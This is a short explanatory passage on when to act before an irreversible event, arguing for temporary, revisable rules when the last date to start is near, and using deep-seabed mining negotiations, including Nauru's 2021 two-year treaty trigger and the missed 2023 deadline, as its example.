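If nobody can name an event that would end the chance to act, the case for acting has to rest on the harm done by each year of delay. If the latest date to start has passed or is close, a temporary or revisable rule is usually safer than waiting or trying to settle everything at once.

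Deep-seabed mining shows how the test works. Companies want to collect metal-rich lumps that grow only a few millimetres in a million years. For any area, the closing event is the start of large-scale mining, because the lumps and the animals that live on them will not return on any human timescale. Governments have negotiated mining rules for more than a decade, and in 2025 one company asked the United States for permission to mine without waiting for the rules. The latest date to start is therefore either very near or already past. A pause would be easier to undo than the mining, since the metal would still be there. But the talks have already produced one false deadline. In 2021 Nauru used a treaty clause that gave governments two years to finish the rules. They missed the July 2023 deadline, and commercial mining did not begin.
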